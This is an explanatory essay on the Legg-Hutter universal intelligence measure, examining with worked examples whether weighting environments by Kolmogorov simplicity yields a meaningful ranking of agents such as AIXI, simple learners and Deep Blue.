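# Does weighting environments by simplicity give a meaningful ranking of intelligence?

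## What does the measure compute, and what would make its ranking meaningful?

The Legg-Hutter measure, also called universal intelligence, is a mathematical definition of machine intelligence. It ranks every possible agent, from a machine that acts at random to a hypothetical perfect learner, by assigning each a single number. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that, unlike IQ tests, did not depend on human language, senses or culture. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they condensed psychologists' definitions into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

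The theory behind the Legg-Hutter measure is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, describes future AI progress as movement along a continuum of machine intelligence, with the theory's perfect agent as the endpoint. Such a continuum needs an order, which in the Legg-Hutter measure comes from a choice of weights that favour simple environments over complex ones. The question is whether this order is meaningful.

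### Agents, environments and value

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The reward takes the place of instructions, so the agent doesn't need to understand language. A trainer teaches a dog the same way, by feeding it when it does the right thing. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so each environment specifies both a world and a task.

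A policy is a rule that maps each history of actions, observations and rewards to the next action, possibly with some randomness. "Agent" and "policy" mean the same thing here because the measure depends only on behaviour. An environment is a rule that fixes the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game of two coins. Each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, 0, 1 or 2, and receives a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a policy that always guesses 1 is right in half the rounds, and one that guesses at random is right in a third. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up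 in 81% of rounds, and the policy that always guesses 1 is right in only 18%. A policy that keeps count of the heads and adjusts its guess would do nearly as well as possible in both versions, and the measure ought to reward that sort of flexibility.

Turning a stream of rewards into one number requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, usually handle this by discounting, which means multiplying a reward i steps ahead by γ^i, for some γ below 1. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 at ten steps and about 0.004 at a hundred,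 so the agent has little reason to plan more than 20 steps ahead.

Legg and Hutter reject a fixed γ because some tasks need a longer horizon than any given γ allows. Leaving γ as a free parameter would produce a family of definitions, and they wanted one. They instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and the timing of rewards is part of each environment. The value of policy π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the expected total reward. The coin game qualifies if a correct guess in round k pays 2^−k dollars. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has a value of 1/2, and guessing at random has a value of 1/3.

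### Complexity and the weights

Legg and Hutter interpret the "wide range of environments" as every computable environment, meaning every one whose probabilities a program can calculate. The outcomes can still be random. For example, a program can easily calculate that a fair coin has a one-half probability of landing heads, even though no short program predicts a run of tosses. Because there are infinitely many computable environments, equal positive weights would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor.

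The measure defines simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The measure extends K to environments by listing them all with a mechanical procedure and defining K(μ), the complexity of environment μ, as the length of the shortest program that outputs μ's number in the list. Legg (2008) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that the size of this number would be a poor guide to complexity. The number 2^1000 is enormous but easy to describe, while a number made of 100 random bits is far smaller but takes more information to specify.

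K is not computable. A short program might run for a very long time before it outputs x, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. One can only approximate K from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs that output x. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition of intelligence that practical tests may approximate.

K also depends on the reference machine. If U and U′ are universal machines, there is an interpreter q, a program that makes U′ behave like U. Any program for U then works on U′ with q in front of it, so complexity on U′ exceeds complexity on U by at most the length of q. The same argument applies in the other direction. Changing the machine therefore changes K by at most a constant that depends on the two machines but not on x, a result called the invariance theorem. In the weights, however, a constant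 of c bits becomes a factor of up to 2^c in either direction, and 20 bits make a factor of about a million, so a change of machine could alter the order of policies.

The weight of an environment μ is 2^−K(μ), so each further bit of description halves it. For these weights to have a finite total, the reference machine must be a prefix machine, one on which no valid program is the beginning of another. Such a machine could have 0, 10 and 110 as programs, but not both 0 and 01. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and record the results as bits, the chance that the record starts with a particular program of length l is 2^−l. No record can start with two different valid programs, since the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, so these probabilities sum to at most 1 (for the three programs above, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8). This is Kraft's inequality. Different environments have different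 shortest programs, so the weights 2^−K(μ) also sum to at most 1. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the corresponding bound among the basic properties of K.

The weights sum to less than 1, so they are not strictly a probability distribution. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, handle such cases by assigning the missing probability to an extra, undefined outcome. The shortfall does not affect the ranking, because normalizing the weights would divide every score by the same total and leave the order unchanged.

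### The formula and its top scorer

With these pieces in place, the Legg-Hutter measure of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ with bounded total reward. V(π, μ) is the "ability to achieve goals" in one environment, the sum supplies the "wide range", and 2^−K(μ) settles how much each environment counts. The weights fall steeply. If one environment takes ten bits more to describe than another, its weight is smaller by a factor of 1,024, and an improvement of 0.001 in the simpler one then outweighs the whole distance from 0 to 1 in the more complex one.

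The sum is also an expected reward. Suppose an environment μ is drawn at random with probability 2^−K(μ), and the policy must act in it without being told which one it is. If no environment is drawn, the policy earns nothing. The policy's expected reward is then Υ(π). The random draw and the environments can be treated together as a single environment, the universal mixture, usually written ξ, so Υ(π) is the value of π in ξ. The same construction works with other weights. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use the term universal prior for any assignment of positive weights, summing to at most 1, to all environments in the class. Simplicity weighting on a given machine is one such prior, and each prior has its own mixture and its own version of Υ.

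The two papers set up the sum slightly differently. The 2007 paper uses computable probability measures with bounded total reward and no explicit discounting. The 2015 analysis uses a larger class of semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 (as if the environment could end), and discounts rewards so that values stay between 0 and 1.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced before the measure existed, is the policy that maximises expected reward in the universal mixture ξ. Legg starts with an agent that has the true environment μ built in, searches through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. He then replaces μ with ξ. The resulting agent begins with the prior weights, shifts weight towards the environments that fit its history, and plans against the updated mixture. It is incomputable. Υ is an agent's value in ξ, which AIXI maximises, so AIXI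 has the top score by construction, provided that both use the same weights. Its top score is therefore no evidence that the weights are good, since any other universal prior would also give the top score to its own optimal policy.

### Four tests for the ranking

Leike and Hutter prove that no policy ranks above another under a rule without weights that requires the higher policy to do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Wherever two policies choose differently, there is an environment that reproduces the history up to that point and then gives full reward forever for one choice and none for the other. Another environment does the same with the rewards swapped. The ranking therefore comes entirely from the weights, and adding up the results assumes that performance in one environment can be traded against performance in another. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions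 of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this as the assumption of commensurability behind the formula.

Legg and Hutter call the measure meaningful because it puts simple agents in a natural order and because a policy with a very high score must perform well in most simple environments. These conditions are reasonable, but a ranking could satisfy both and still order lower-scoring agents by an arbitrary choice of weights. A meaningful ranking should pass four tests.

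The separation test is whether the scores differ between policies. The measure can fail this test. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior under which all policies get the same score.

To pass the convention test, the ranking must stay the same when someone changes a choice that has nothing to do with intelligence. The obvious candidate for such a choice is the reference machine. Legg and Hutter concede that relative intelligence can change with the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines, but they don't prove it.

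Under the relevance test, differences in score should come from tasks that call for learning, planning or some other recognisable part of intelligence. An environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot affect the ranking. An environment that rewards pressing the left button first does affect the ranking, but for a reason unrelated to intelligence.

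The clear-case test checks the measure's order against pairs of agents whose ranking nearly everyone agrees on. Legg and Hutter supply several agents for this. The lowest acts uniformly at random. A basic learner ranks above it by keeping a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations and taking the best-looking action 90% of the time. A learner that remembers two cycles ranks higher, since it can succeed in a game that rewards only switching between two actions. A learner that also looks two rewards ahead ranks higher still. It will climb a playground slide, which gives no reward on the way up and a large one on the way down, while the learners that don't look as far ahead mostly stay at the bottom and collect a small reward for resting. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, belongs below the basic learner because it can only play chess.

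Legg and Hutter argue that Υ reproduces this order. The intuition is sound, but their argument relies on unproved claims, such as that the basic learner beats random action in almost all environments. Even if that claim is true, the basic learner could still score lower than random action, because Υ weights environments by simplicity, and a few with large weights can outweigh all the others.

All four tests concern the order of the scores, not their size. Legg and Hutter list it as a virtue that Υ is a real number on a single scale, and such a number can seem to show how much more intelligent one agent is than another. Suppose three policies score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If we halve all the weights and give the freed half to an environment where every policy gets the full reward of 1, the result is still a universal prior, and the scores become 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. The order is the same, but the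 top policy's score has gone from twice the bottom one's to about a sixth more. Ratios of scores therefore carry no information about intelligence. The gaps between scores have also halved. They keep their proportions to each other here, but a less uniform change of weights would alter those too.

Small gaps also matter for the separation test. Υ is incomputable, so anyone using the ranking must estimate Υ from a finite sample of environments, and two policies whose scores differ only in the ninth decimal place will appear tied in any sample of practical size.

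## Why weight environments by simplicity rather than difficulty?

Since equal weights are impossible, the measure has to favour some environments, and Legg and Hutter favour simple ones. This isn't obviously the right choice. Exams tend to give more marks for harder questions, and the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, whom Legg and Hutter quote, describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Their reason for favouring simplicity has to do with what an agent can know about its environment.

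### The argument from Occam's razor

An agent doesn't know at first which environment it is in. Its only evidence is its history, and the environments that fit that history are its hypotheses. More observations can rule out more hypotheses, but two environments can behave identically for a million cycles and then differ, so no amount of data leaves only one. The agent needs another way to choose, and the usual advice is to follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

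Legg and Hutter's first example is a common IQ question, which gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number. Nearly everyone answers 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. This polynomial equals 2k + 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), and the second term is zero for the first four numbers and 48 for the fifth. If we replace the 2 in front of the brackets with another number c, the fifth number becomes 10 + 24c, so a formula of this kind exists for any next number. Since both 10 and 58 fit the four given numbers, an examiner who marks 10 as correct is rewarding the use of Occam's razor.

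In the second example, a questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" If you say yes, he gives you the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes every time. But in the 13th round, the questioner will shoot a player who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew. A test of intelligence should therefore reward correct use of Occam's razor on average, even if the razor sometimes leads to disaster.

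Simplicity weighting does this, as a little arithmetic on the same game shows. Suppose each note is worth 1/20 of a unit of reward, and compare the deadly game with an honest one that has no gun. A player who always says yes earns 1 in the honest game and 12/20 in the deadly one. A player who says no only in round 13 earns 19/20 in both. Caution in that round costs 1/20 in the honest game and gains 7/20 in the deadly one, so with equal weights the cautious player would come out ahead. But a program for the deadly game has to specify the gun and the number 13. If that takes three extra bits, the honest game weighs eight times as much, and always saying yes scores higher. (Death costs the player only the notes he would have gone on to win, because nothing except reward enters the score.)

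An agent can apply Occam's razor without always following the simplest hypothesis because, as Legg points out, many slightly more complex hypotheses can together outweigh it. One 10-bit hypothesis has a weight of 2^−10, while eight 12-bit hypotheses have a combined weight of 2^−9. If those eight agree on what comes next, the agent should bet on their prediction.

The razor supports weights that fall with complexity, but it also doesn't determine how fast they should fall. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit, which they consider the natural choice because a bit has two possible states. Weights of 4^−K would also favor simpler environments, but more strongly.

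### Complexity is not difficulty

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with a rich set of relationships between actions and observations, which takes a long program to describe. An agent there will probably fail to predict what it sees next, but it can't do badly, because the environment gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter conclude that a problem is difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. In this environment, an agent that does nothing is a good solution, so the environment is as easy as possible.

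Occam's razor uses a hypothesis's complexity to assign the probability that it is the correct model of the environment. That probability doesn't depend on how much of the model the agent needs to collect reward. Legg illustrates this with two environments, one simple and one complex, that both always give the maximum reward. They are equally easy, but an agent that uses the razor will consider the simple one more likely. For a test to reward that agent on average, environments have to appear about as often as the agent expects, so the weights have to be based on complexity.

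Difficulty alone could not set the weights, because infinitely many environments are equally easy. An environment that always gives full reward stays just as easy however much irrelevant detail we add to it. Giving all these environments the same positive weight would again produce an infinite total.

Legg's thesis is a little less strict than the 2007 paper. He calls his reading of Occam's razor fairly strict, and allows that weighting by the complexity of the simplest good solution "may have some merit". His example is prediction algorithms that pool the advice of several "experts", where giving simpler experts more weight can work well in practice.

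### Do the example agents come out in the right order?

Legg and Hutter intend random action to rank lowest, followed by the basic learner, the learner with a two-cycle memory, and the learner that also looks two rewards ahead. Two small environments separate the three learners.

The first environment has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward of 2^−k in cycle k if the agent's action differs from its previous one. Switching every time yields a total reward of 1/2. The basic learner can't discover this because its table doesn't record the learner's last action. In the second environment, the playground slide, an agent at the bottom in cycle k receives 2^−(k+4) for resting and nothing for climbing. An agent at the top slides down whatever it does, and receives 2^−k if this happens in cycle k. Always resting yields a total of 1/16, and always climbing yields 1/3.

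These sums are easy to verify, but they only establish that one strategy beats another in a particular environment. Ranking agents by total score requires much more, and Legg and Hutter's wording is less precise here. Besides the unproved claim about "almost all" environments, they say that random action will "typically" do poorly. They also say that the learner with the longer memory has a higher value "in general" because it generalises the basic learner, and that the learner that looks ahead does too because its choices are closer to what the value function measures. They don't prove these claims either, and they add that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

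The claims have exceptions. On the slide, an agent that acts uniformly at random climbs half the time and earns 0.225. If the short-sighted learners behave as Legg and Hutter describe, resting except when a random action sends them up, they earn about 0.08. In the alternating environment, the basic learner can also expect to earn less than a random agent after its first rewarded switch. It attributes the reward to the action it switched to and repeats that action 95% of the time, which earns nothing, while the random agent keeps switching half the time.

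A longer memory also has disadvantages. In an environment that gives a reward of 2^−k for "up" in each cycle k, the basic learner has to discover only once that "up" is rewarded. The learner with a two-cycle memory keeps separate statistics for each recent history, so it has to rediscover this for each one, while the rewards halve every cycle. As Legg and Hutter describe it, its table also records the last two rewards. In the alternating environment each reward is a different number, so after a rewarded switch the learner is always in a situation it has never seen before. Recording only whether a reward arrived would fix this, but would make it a different agent.

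These exceptions don't show that the total scores come out in the wrong order, but they are very simple environments, which have large weights. An experiment in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) gives better support for the intended order. It used random programs from a simple reference machine as test environments, and the agents that the researchers expected to be more intelligent scored higher in every test. The researchers had tried only one reference machine, and they acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

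Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue's score must be very low, since chess has a small weight and the machine does badly in every other environment. The claim about chess is easy to accept. If a program for chess took 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2^−1000 to the score, or about 10^−301. The claim about other environments is harder to assess, because a policy has to specify an action for every history, and "only plays chess" leaves open what Deep Blue does when the environment isn't chess, which determines practically its whole score.

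Legg's thesis also compares Deep Blue with an agent that can learn to predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111…. This agent ranks above Deep Blue because short programs generate these sequences, a result Legg himself finds counter-intuitive. He replies that such cases arise only with artificial constructions, since any human who can play chess can also predict a row of zeros. That is true of humans, but the measure is supposed to rank machines. The measure therefore fails the clear-case test here, or at least ranks these two agents in a way that conflicts with Legg's intuition.

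Legg and Hutter also call the measure meaningful because, they argue, a very high scorer would be a powerful and flexible piece of technology, whether or not one calls it intelligent. To make this precise, take the gap in each environment μ between the best value any policy can reach and the value π reaches. If the weighted gaps add up to ε, no single weighted gap exceeds ε, so the gap in μ is at most ε · 2^K(μ). When ε is 2^−20, π falls short by at most about 0.001 in any environment of 10 bits. For an environment of 20 bits the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. No policy can bring ε down to zero, since even AIXI has to learn which environment it is in. The bound is informative for agents with a small ε, but most comparisons involve agents with much lower scores, for which it guarantees very little.

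### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argues that Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor to the wrong thing. In Solomonoff induction, the theory of prediction on which their work draws, an agent looks for programs that reproduce what it has observed, and the razor recommends short answers. In the Legg-Hutter measure, the programs are environments, which are the problems the agent must solve. Longer programs pose harder problems, so arguably they should count for more.

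Existing intelligence tests give this some support. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, describe the C-test, a set of letter series graded by a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time. The series a, d, g, j, whose next letter is m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two simpler series and continues with g, has a complexity of 12. People's results on the C-test correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. Occam's razor applies within each question, since the simplest pattern gives the right answer, but the questions also get harder as their patterns get longer.

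A hard environment must have a long program, though some environments with long programs are easy, such as the complex one that always gives full reward. Consider a planning program that reads the description of an environment μ and searches for a plan that earns some required amount of reward. If that amount is achievable, the planner together with the shortest description of μ is itself an acceptable policy for μ. The simplest acceptable policy is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than that description, so simplicity weighting gives every very hard environment a very small weight.

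Hibbard concedes that this is partly unavoidable. If infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must approach zero as complexity goes to infinity. But this restricts the weights only in the limit, so they could rise with complexity up to 1,000 bits, for example, and fall after that. Hibbard's own model uses finite-state machines with a minimum and a maximum number of states, which leaves finitely many environments, and he allows the more complex ones to have greater weight.

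Hibbard also mentions, on the other side, that coin tosses produce shorter programs more often, with each additional bit halving the chance. This would justify halving the weight for each bit, which the razor alone did not. But it does so only if we want to weight environments by how often coin tosses would produce them, and Hibbard says only that we may want to.

A shorter conference paper with the same title includes the objection about questions and answers, although reviewers had discouraged it, and gives another reason for simplicity weights. Hibbard argues there that a useful measure has to favour environments in which an agent can predict the future from the past, and that agents can more easily learn the behaviour of environments that short programs generate. This is a good reason to include learnable environments, but in giving it Hibbard also grants the original complaint that the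 heavily weighted environments are easier to learn.

### How much the razor settles

Hibbard's distinction is not entirely sharp, because the same program can be both the question the tester sets, as an environment, and the answer the agent has to find. Occam's razor helps the agent on average only if the tester picks environments roughly as an agent using the razor would expect, so the argument from Occam holds to that extent. But it assumes that using the razor is part of intelligence. The test can't provide evidence for that assumption, since a tester who chose other weights could make using the razor lower an agent's score.

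But the argument applies only to environments that the agent can't yet tell apart. Suppose every environment in a test begins by showing what kind of task it is, perhaps "chess" or "sequence". After that first observation, the agent only has to choose between hypotheses of one kind. If the tester multiplies the weights of all the chess environments by the same large factor, and scales down the rest by a common factor to keep the total below 1, the relative weights of the hypotheses within each kind stay the same. The same policy is therefore still optimal, and a test with either set of weights rewards correct use of the razor.

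The order of lesser policies can still change. The agent that predicts rows of zeros and ones beats Deep Blue under simplicity weights, but Deep Blue wins if the chess environments get enough extra weight. Which ranking is right depends on how much chess should count compared with sequences. Occam's razor doesn't settle that, because it is a rule for choosing between hypotheses that fit the same data.

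## Do the simplest environments decide who ranks higher?

The agent that predicts rows of zeros and ones ranks above Deep Blue because a few very short programs generate the sequences it predicts. Perhaps a small number of simple environments determine the whole ranking, and the rest hardly count. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes simplicity weighting as intuitive but open to the criticism that it gives the simplest problems a very high weight. How much this harms the ranking depends on which simple problems get that weight.

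### How much weight the simple environments have

Hibbard points out that, for any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. This follows from the weights having a finite total. If we add up the weights from heaviest to lightest, the running total eventually comes within any small distance ε of the full total, so the remaining environments together weigh less than ε. Since no value exceeds 1, they add less than ε to any agent's score. The argument doesn't depend on programs or complexity, so it applies to every universal prior.

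Alexander (2019) writes in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's performance in those with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines its score. The first claim is easy to verify. Fewer than 2^101 programs have 100 bits or fewer, so only finitely many environments are that simple, and infinitely many are more complex. But 2^101 is about 2.5 × 10^30, far more environments than anyone could test.

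Alexander doesn't prove the second half, and the right cut-off depends on the reference machine. As the cut-off rises, the combined weight of the environments above it also shrinks much more slowly than the weight of a single environment. Consider environments that reward pressing the left button while they display a fixed string of 1,000 bits, one bit per cycle. There are 2^1000 of them, one for each string. A program for one can consist of the string and a part that handles everything else, which might take 40 bits. Each environment then weighs at least 2^−1040, and all of them together weigh at least 2^−40. More than half have a complexity of at least 999 bits, because fewer than 2^999 programs are shorter than that. Environments of 999 bits or more therefore have a combined weight above 2^−41, or about 4.5 × 10^−13, although none of them weighs more than 2^−999.

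That is still very little, so these numbers don't contradict Alexander. The strings are added to the same easy task without changing it, so part of the weight on complex environments also goes to simple tasks.

Under simplicity weighting, one simple environment can count for much more than all the environments above some level of complexity combined. In a later paper, *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard says that we don't judge human intelligence this way. The comparison has some force, but people usually assume that another adult can manage the simple tasks, and they can't assume that about an arbitrary machine.

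Complex environments can affect the ranking even though the amount they can add to a score is limited. Suppose the environments outside some finite set have a total weight of less than ε. If policy A leads policy B by more than ε within the set, the environments outside it can't reverse that lead, but they can reverse a smaller one. If two policies do equally well in every simple environment, the complex ones alone determine their order.

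### Environments that cannot change the order

Leike and Hutter mention two environments in which every policy does equally well. They call them heaven, which always gives a reward of 1, and hell, which always gives 0. Both presumably have short programs on an ordinary reference machine, and so large weights. Heaven adds its full weight to every policy's score and hell adds nothing, so no policy can score exactly 0 or exactly 1.

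If heaven has weight 1/2 and hell has weight 1/4, every score lies between 0.5 and 0.75. But these two environments add the same amount to every agent's score, so they don't change the order. An objection based only on such environments applies to the scale of the scores, not the ranking.

An environment that rewards pressing left affects the ranking, although a policy can get the top score there without learning anything. No environment requires learning if it is used alone and contains no randomness, however complex it is. Alexander proves that for every agent, even the best learner, there is another that earns the same total reward in that environment while ignoring all observations and rewards. The second agent just repeats the list of actions that the first one takes there.

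No fixed list of actions does well in two environments if one rewards pressing left, the other rewards pressing right, and they look the same until the first reward arrives. To do well in both, an agent needs to notice what earned a reward and act on it. Simple environments that test nothing individually can therefore test learning when the measure adds up their scores. This is a reason to include them, but it depends on their relative weights. If the environment that rewards pressing left has enough weight, an agent that always presses left can outscore one that learns.

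### How speed on easy tasks can outweigh a hard one

The objection is more serious when all the agents can solve the simple tasks. The following invented example has only six environments and uses round numbers for the weights. Each environment has 20 cycles in which the agent can earn reward, and each correct action earns 1/20. One environment rewards every action, and another rewards none. In the hard task, the agent sees a problem before these cycles begin and then earns reward for each correct step of a solution. Learner S is quick at easy tasks, and learner D is slightly slower at them but masters the hard one.

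| Environment | Weight | Value of S | Value of D | Effect on S's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never pays | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left pays | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.00625 |
| Right pays | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.85 | +0.003125 |
| Alternation pays | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hard task | 1/64 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.00625 |

S scores about 0.703 and D scores 0.700, so S ranks higher. When a single button gives the reward, S makes two mistakes in 20 cycles on average, and D makes three. In the hard task, S gets 12 of the 20 steps right and D gets them all right. The extra mistake D makes when the left button gives the reward cancels its whole advantage in the hard task, and the extra mistake it makes when the right button gives the reward puts it behind S.

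Removing the first two environments, which always or never give reward, lowers the scores to about 0.203 for S and 0.200 for D, but S leads by exactly the same amount. These environments therefore don't affect which agent ranks higher, even though they have three quarters of the possible weight. S ranks higher because of the ratio between the weights of the easy tasks and the weight of the hard one.

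The order in the example is easy to reverse. If the program for the hard task were one bit shorter, its weight would double to 1/32, and D would lead by as much as it now trails. The six weights add up to only 63/64. A real machine would have infinitely many other environments, and if they shared the missing 1/64, they could change the difference between the scores by up to 0.0156, which is five times S's lead. To be sure of the order, we would have to include more environments until the total weight of those left out was less than the lead.

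But six bits is unrealistically short for a program that defines a hard task. Suppose it took 20 bits, with the other weights unchanged. D's advantage on that task would be worth 0.4 × 2^−20, or about 0.0000004. D would cancel this advantage by making just one more mistake than S in every 25,000 runs of each of the two button tasks. Tasks that people consider difficult probably need programs much longer than 20 bits. Giving the hard task more weight would help D, but Occam's razor doesn't justify doing so.

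*Left pays* and *right pays* don't simply fail the relevance test, since an agent has to find the correct button, and finding it quickly is part of learning well. But the weight they get relative to the hard task seems wrong. Avoiding one mistake in *left pays* adds exactly as much to D's score as going from 12 correct steps to 20 in the hard task. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* presents the Legg-Hutter measure's continuity as an advantage over the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails, because a continuous measure gives more information about incremental progress. The measure does register small improvements, but it can also count a large improvement at a hard task as less than a trivial one at an easy task.

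In practice, the environments that always or never give a reward make such small gaps hard to detect. Suppose a tester draws environments at random according to their weights and averages each agent's results. If the tester draws separate samples for S and D, about three quarters of the draws reflect only whether the agent happened to get an environment that always gives a reward or one that never does. The tester would need about 150,000 draws per agent before S's lead was twice its standard error (the typical size of the sampling error). If both agents face the same environments, these results cancel, and about 1,200 draws are enough. Even then, the test would establish only that S makes slightly fewer mistakes on the button tasks and that this outweighs D's success at the hard one.

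### Lucky first actions

The timing of rewards can increase the influence of simple environments further. In the example, every correct action earned the same reward. If a correct action in cycle k earns 2^−k instead, as in several of Legg and Hutter's examples, the first action is worth half the total reward. The agent has to choose that action before it has received any reward to learn from.

According to Hibbard, the measure can produce unintuitive results partly because it multiplies an environment's weight by the weight of a time step, so a lucky choice at an early step of a simple environment may count for more than good choices in a very difficult one. For example, one policy might always press left, while a learner presses right first and then sticks with whichever button gives rewards. If a correct press at step k earns 2^−k, the always-left policy earns a total of 1 when left is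 correct and 0 when right is correct, while the learner earns 1/2 and 1, respectively.

If the two environments have equal weights, the learner scores higher. If *left pays* weighs twice as much as *right pays*, as in the table, the two policies tie on this pair. With any larger ratio, the always-left policy scores higher, even though it never learns. A two-bit difference in program length is therefore enough for a lucky policy to outscore one that learns. Spreading the reward over 20 equal payments would help the learner a great deal, since it would then lose only 1/20 of the reward through a wrong first guess. The always-left policy could then win only if *left pays* weighed more than 20 times as much as *right pays*.

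Hibbard also considers using the same schedule of time weights in every environment. More complex environments take longer to learn, so most of the weight would eventually fall on steps before even the best agents had learned what to do, and they would score almost nothing. Complex environments would then have even less influence, because their small weights would be multiplied by small scores. Hibbard suggests using different schedules for different environments. Legg and Hutter's original definition already allows this, since the timing of rewards is part of each environment, but the discounted version that Leike and Hutter analyse uses one schedule for all of them.

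One could instead measure performance only after the agent has had time to learn. Hibbard observes in his 2011 paper that we give people time to learn before we judge their intelligence. But he grants in his earlier paper that speed of learning is part of intelligence, and a score that started late would give a fast learner no credit for being fast. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that, in the very long run, an agent might succeed without much intelligence by trying a vast number of possible solutions. So there is good reason to count early rewards, but the more they count, the more the ranking depends on what an agent happens to do before it knows anything.

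### Lookup tables

Leike and Hutter prove (Theorem 11) that a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy, including the incomputable AIXI, by copying only that policy's early actions. In the proof, the computable policy follows a lookup table for the first k steps, which lists what the original policy would do after each possible history. After step k, it repeats one fixed action forever.

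The proof relies on discounting. If two policies behave identically for k steps, they earn the same expected rewards during those steps in every environment. Their values can then differ only because of later rewards, and by at most the share of the total discount weight that remains after step k. If each reward counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before, that share is 0.95^k, which falls below 0.01 at k = 90. A table that copies AIXI for 90 steps therefore scores within 0.01 of AIXI, whatever it does afterwards. Because the bound holds in every environment, it also holds for the total score under any weights.

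The table is finite because the number of possible actions and observations is finite, but even with only two possible combinations of observation and reward per step, it needs 2^90 − 1 entries, or about 10^27. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to fill them in. A finite table is computable because some program contains it, but to write that program, someone would still have to find AIXI's actions.

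A slightly weaker statement holds for Legg and Hutter's original definition, which has no common discounting. A policy's score is the sum of the weighted rewards it expects at each step. These weighted rewards are never negative and their total is finite, so the part of the total that comes after step k shrinks towards zero as k grows. A table that copies the policy for enough steps will therefore score at most slightly less than the policy, and it might score more if the fixed action it takes afterwards is a good one.

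So every policy that falls short of the top score ranks below some lookup table, even though the policy may go on learning forever and the table stops responding to anything after step k. This seems like a serious failure of the relevance test. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine, a giant table of answers, to argue that good behaviour in a Turing test need not show intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

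Their answer is reasonable for the first k steps. A table that copies AIXI also copies its way of learning, since the entries depend on the history, and no behavioural test could tell the two apart during that time. The answer works less well after that, because at step k the table becomes useless in any environment that needs continued attention, yet its score hardly changes. For every policy, there is some number of steps after which its behaviour has almost no effect on its score. Together with Hibbard's observation about weights, this means that a policy's behaviour in a finite set of environments, over a finite time, determines its score to any desired accuracy. The set may be very large and the time very long, but how an agent copes with ever more complex environments over an unlimited life has almost no effect on its score.

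### When good agents do well on both

A defender of simplicity weighting can reply that an agent that fails simple tasks isn't very general, whatever else it can do, and that an excellent agent will do well on both simple and hard tasks. Legg and Hutter describe a very smart agent in roughly this way.

The invented example supports this for excellent agents. An agent can see the hard task's problem before the rewarded cycles begin, so it could behave like S until it sees such a problem and like D from then on. It would score about 0.709 and rank above both, so the weights don't force an agent to give up hard tasks to do well at easy ones.

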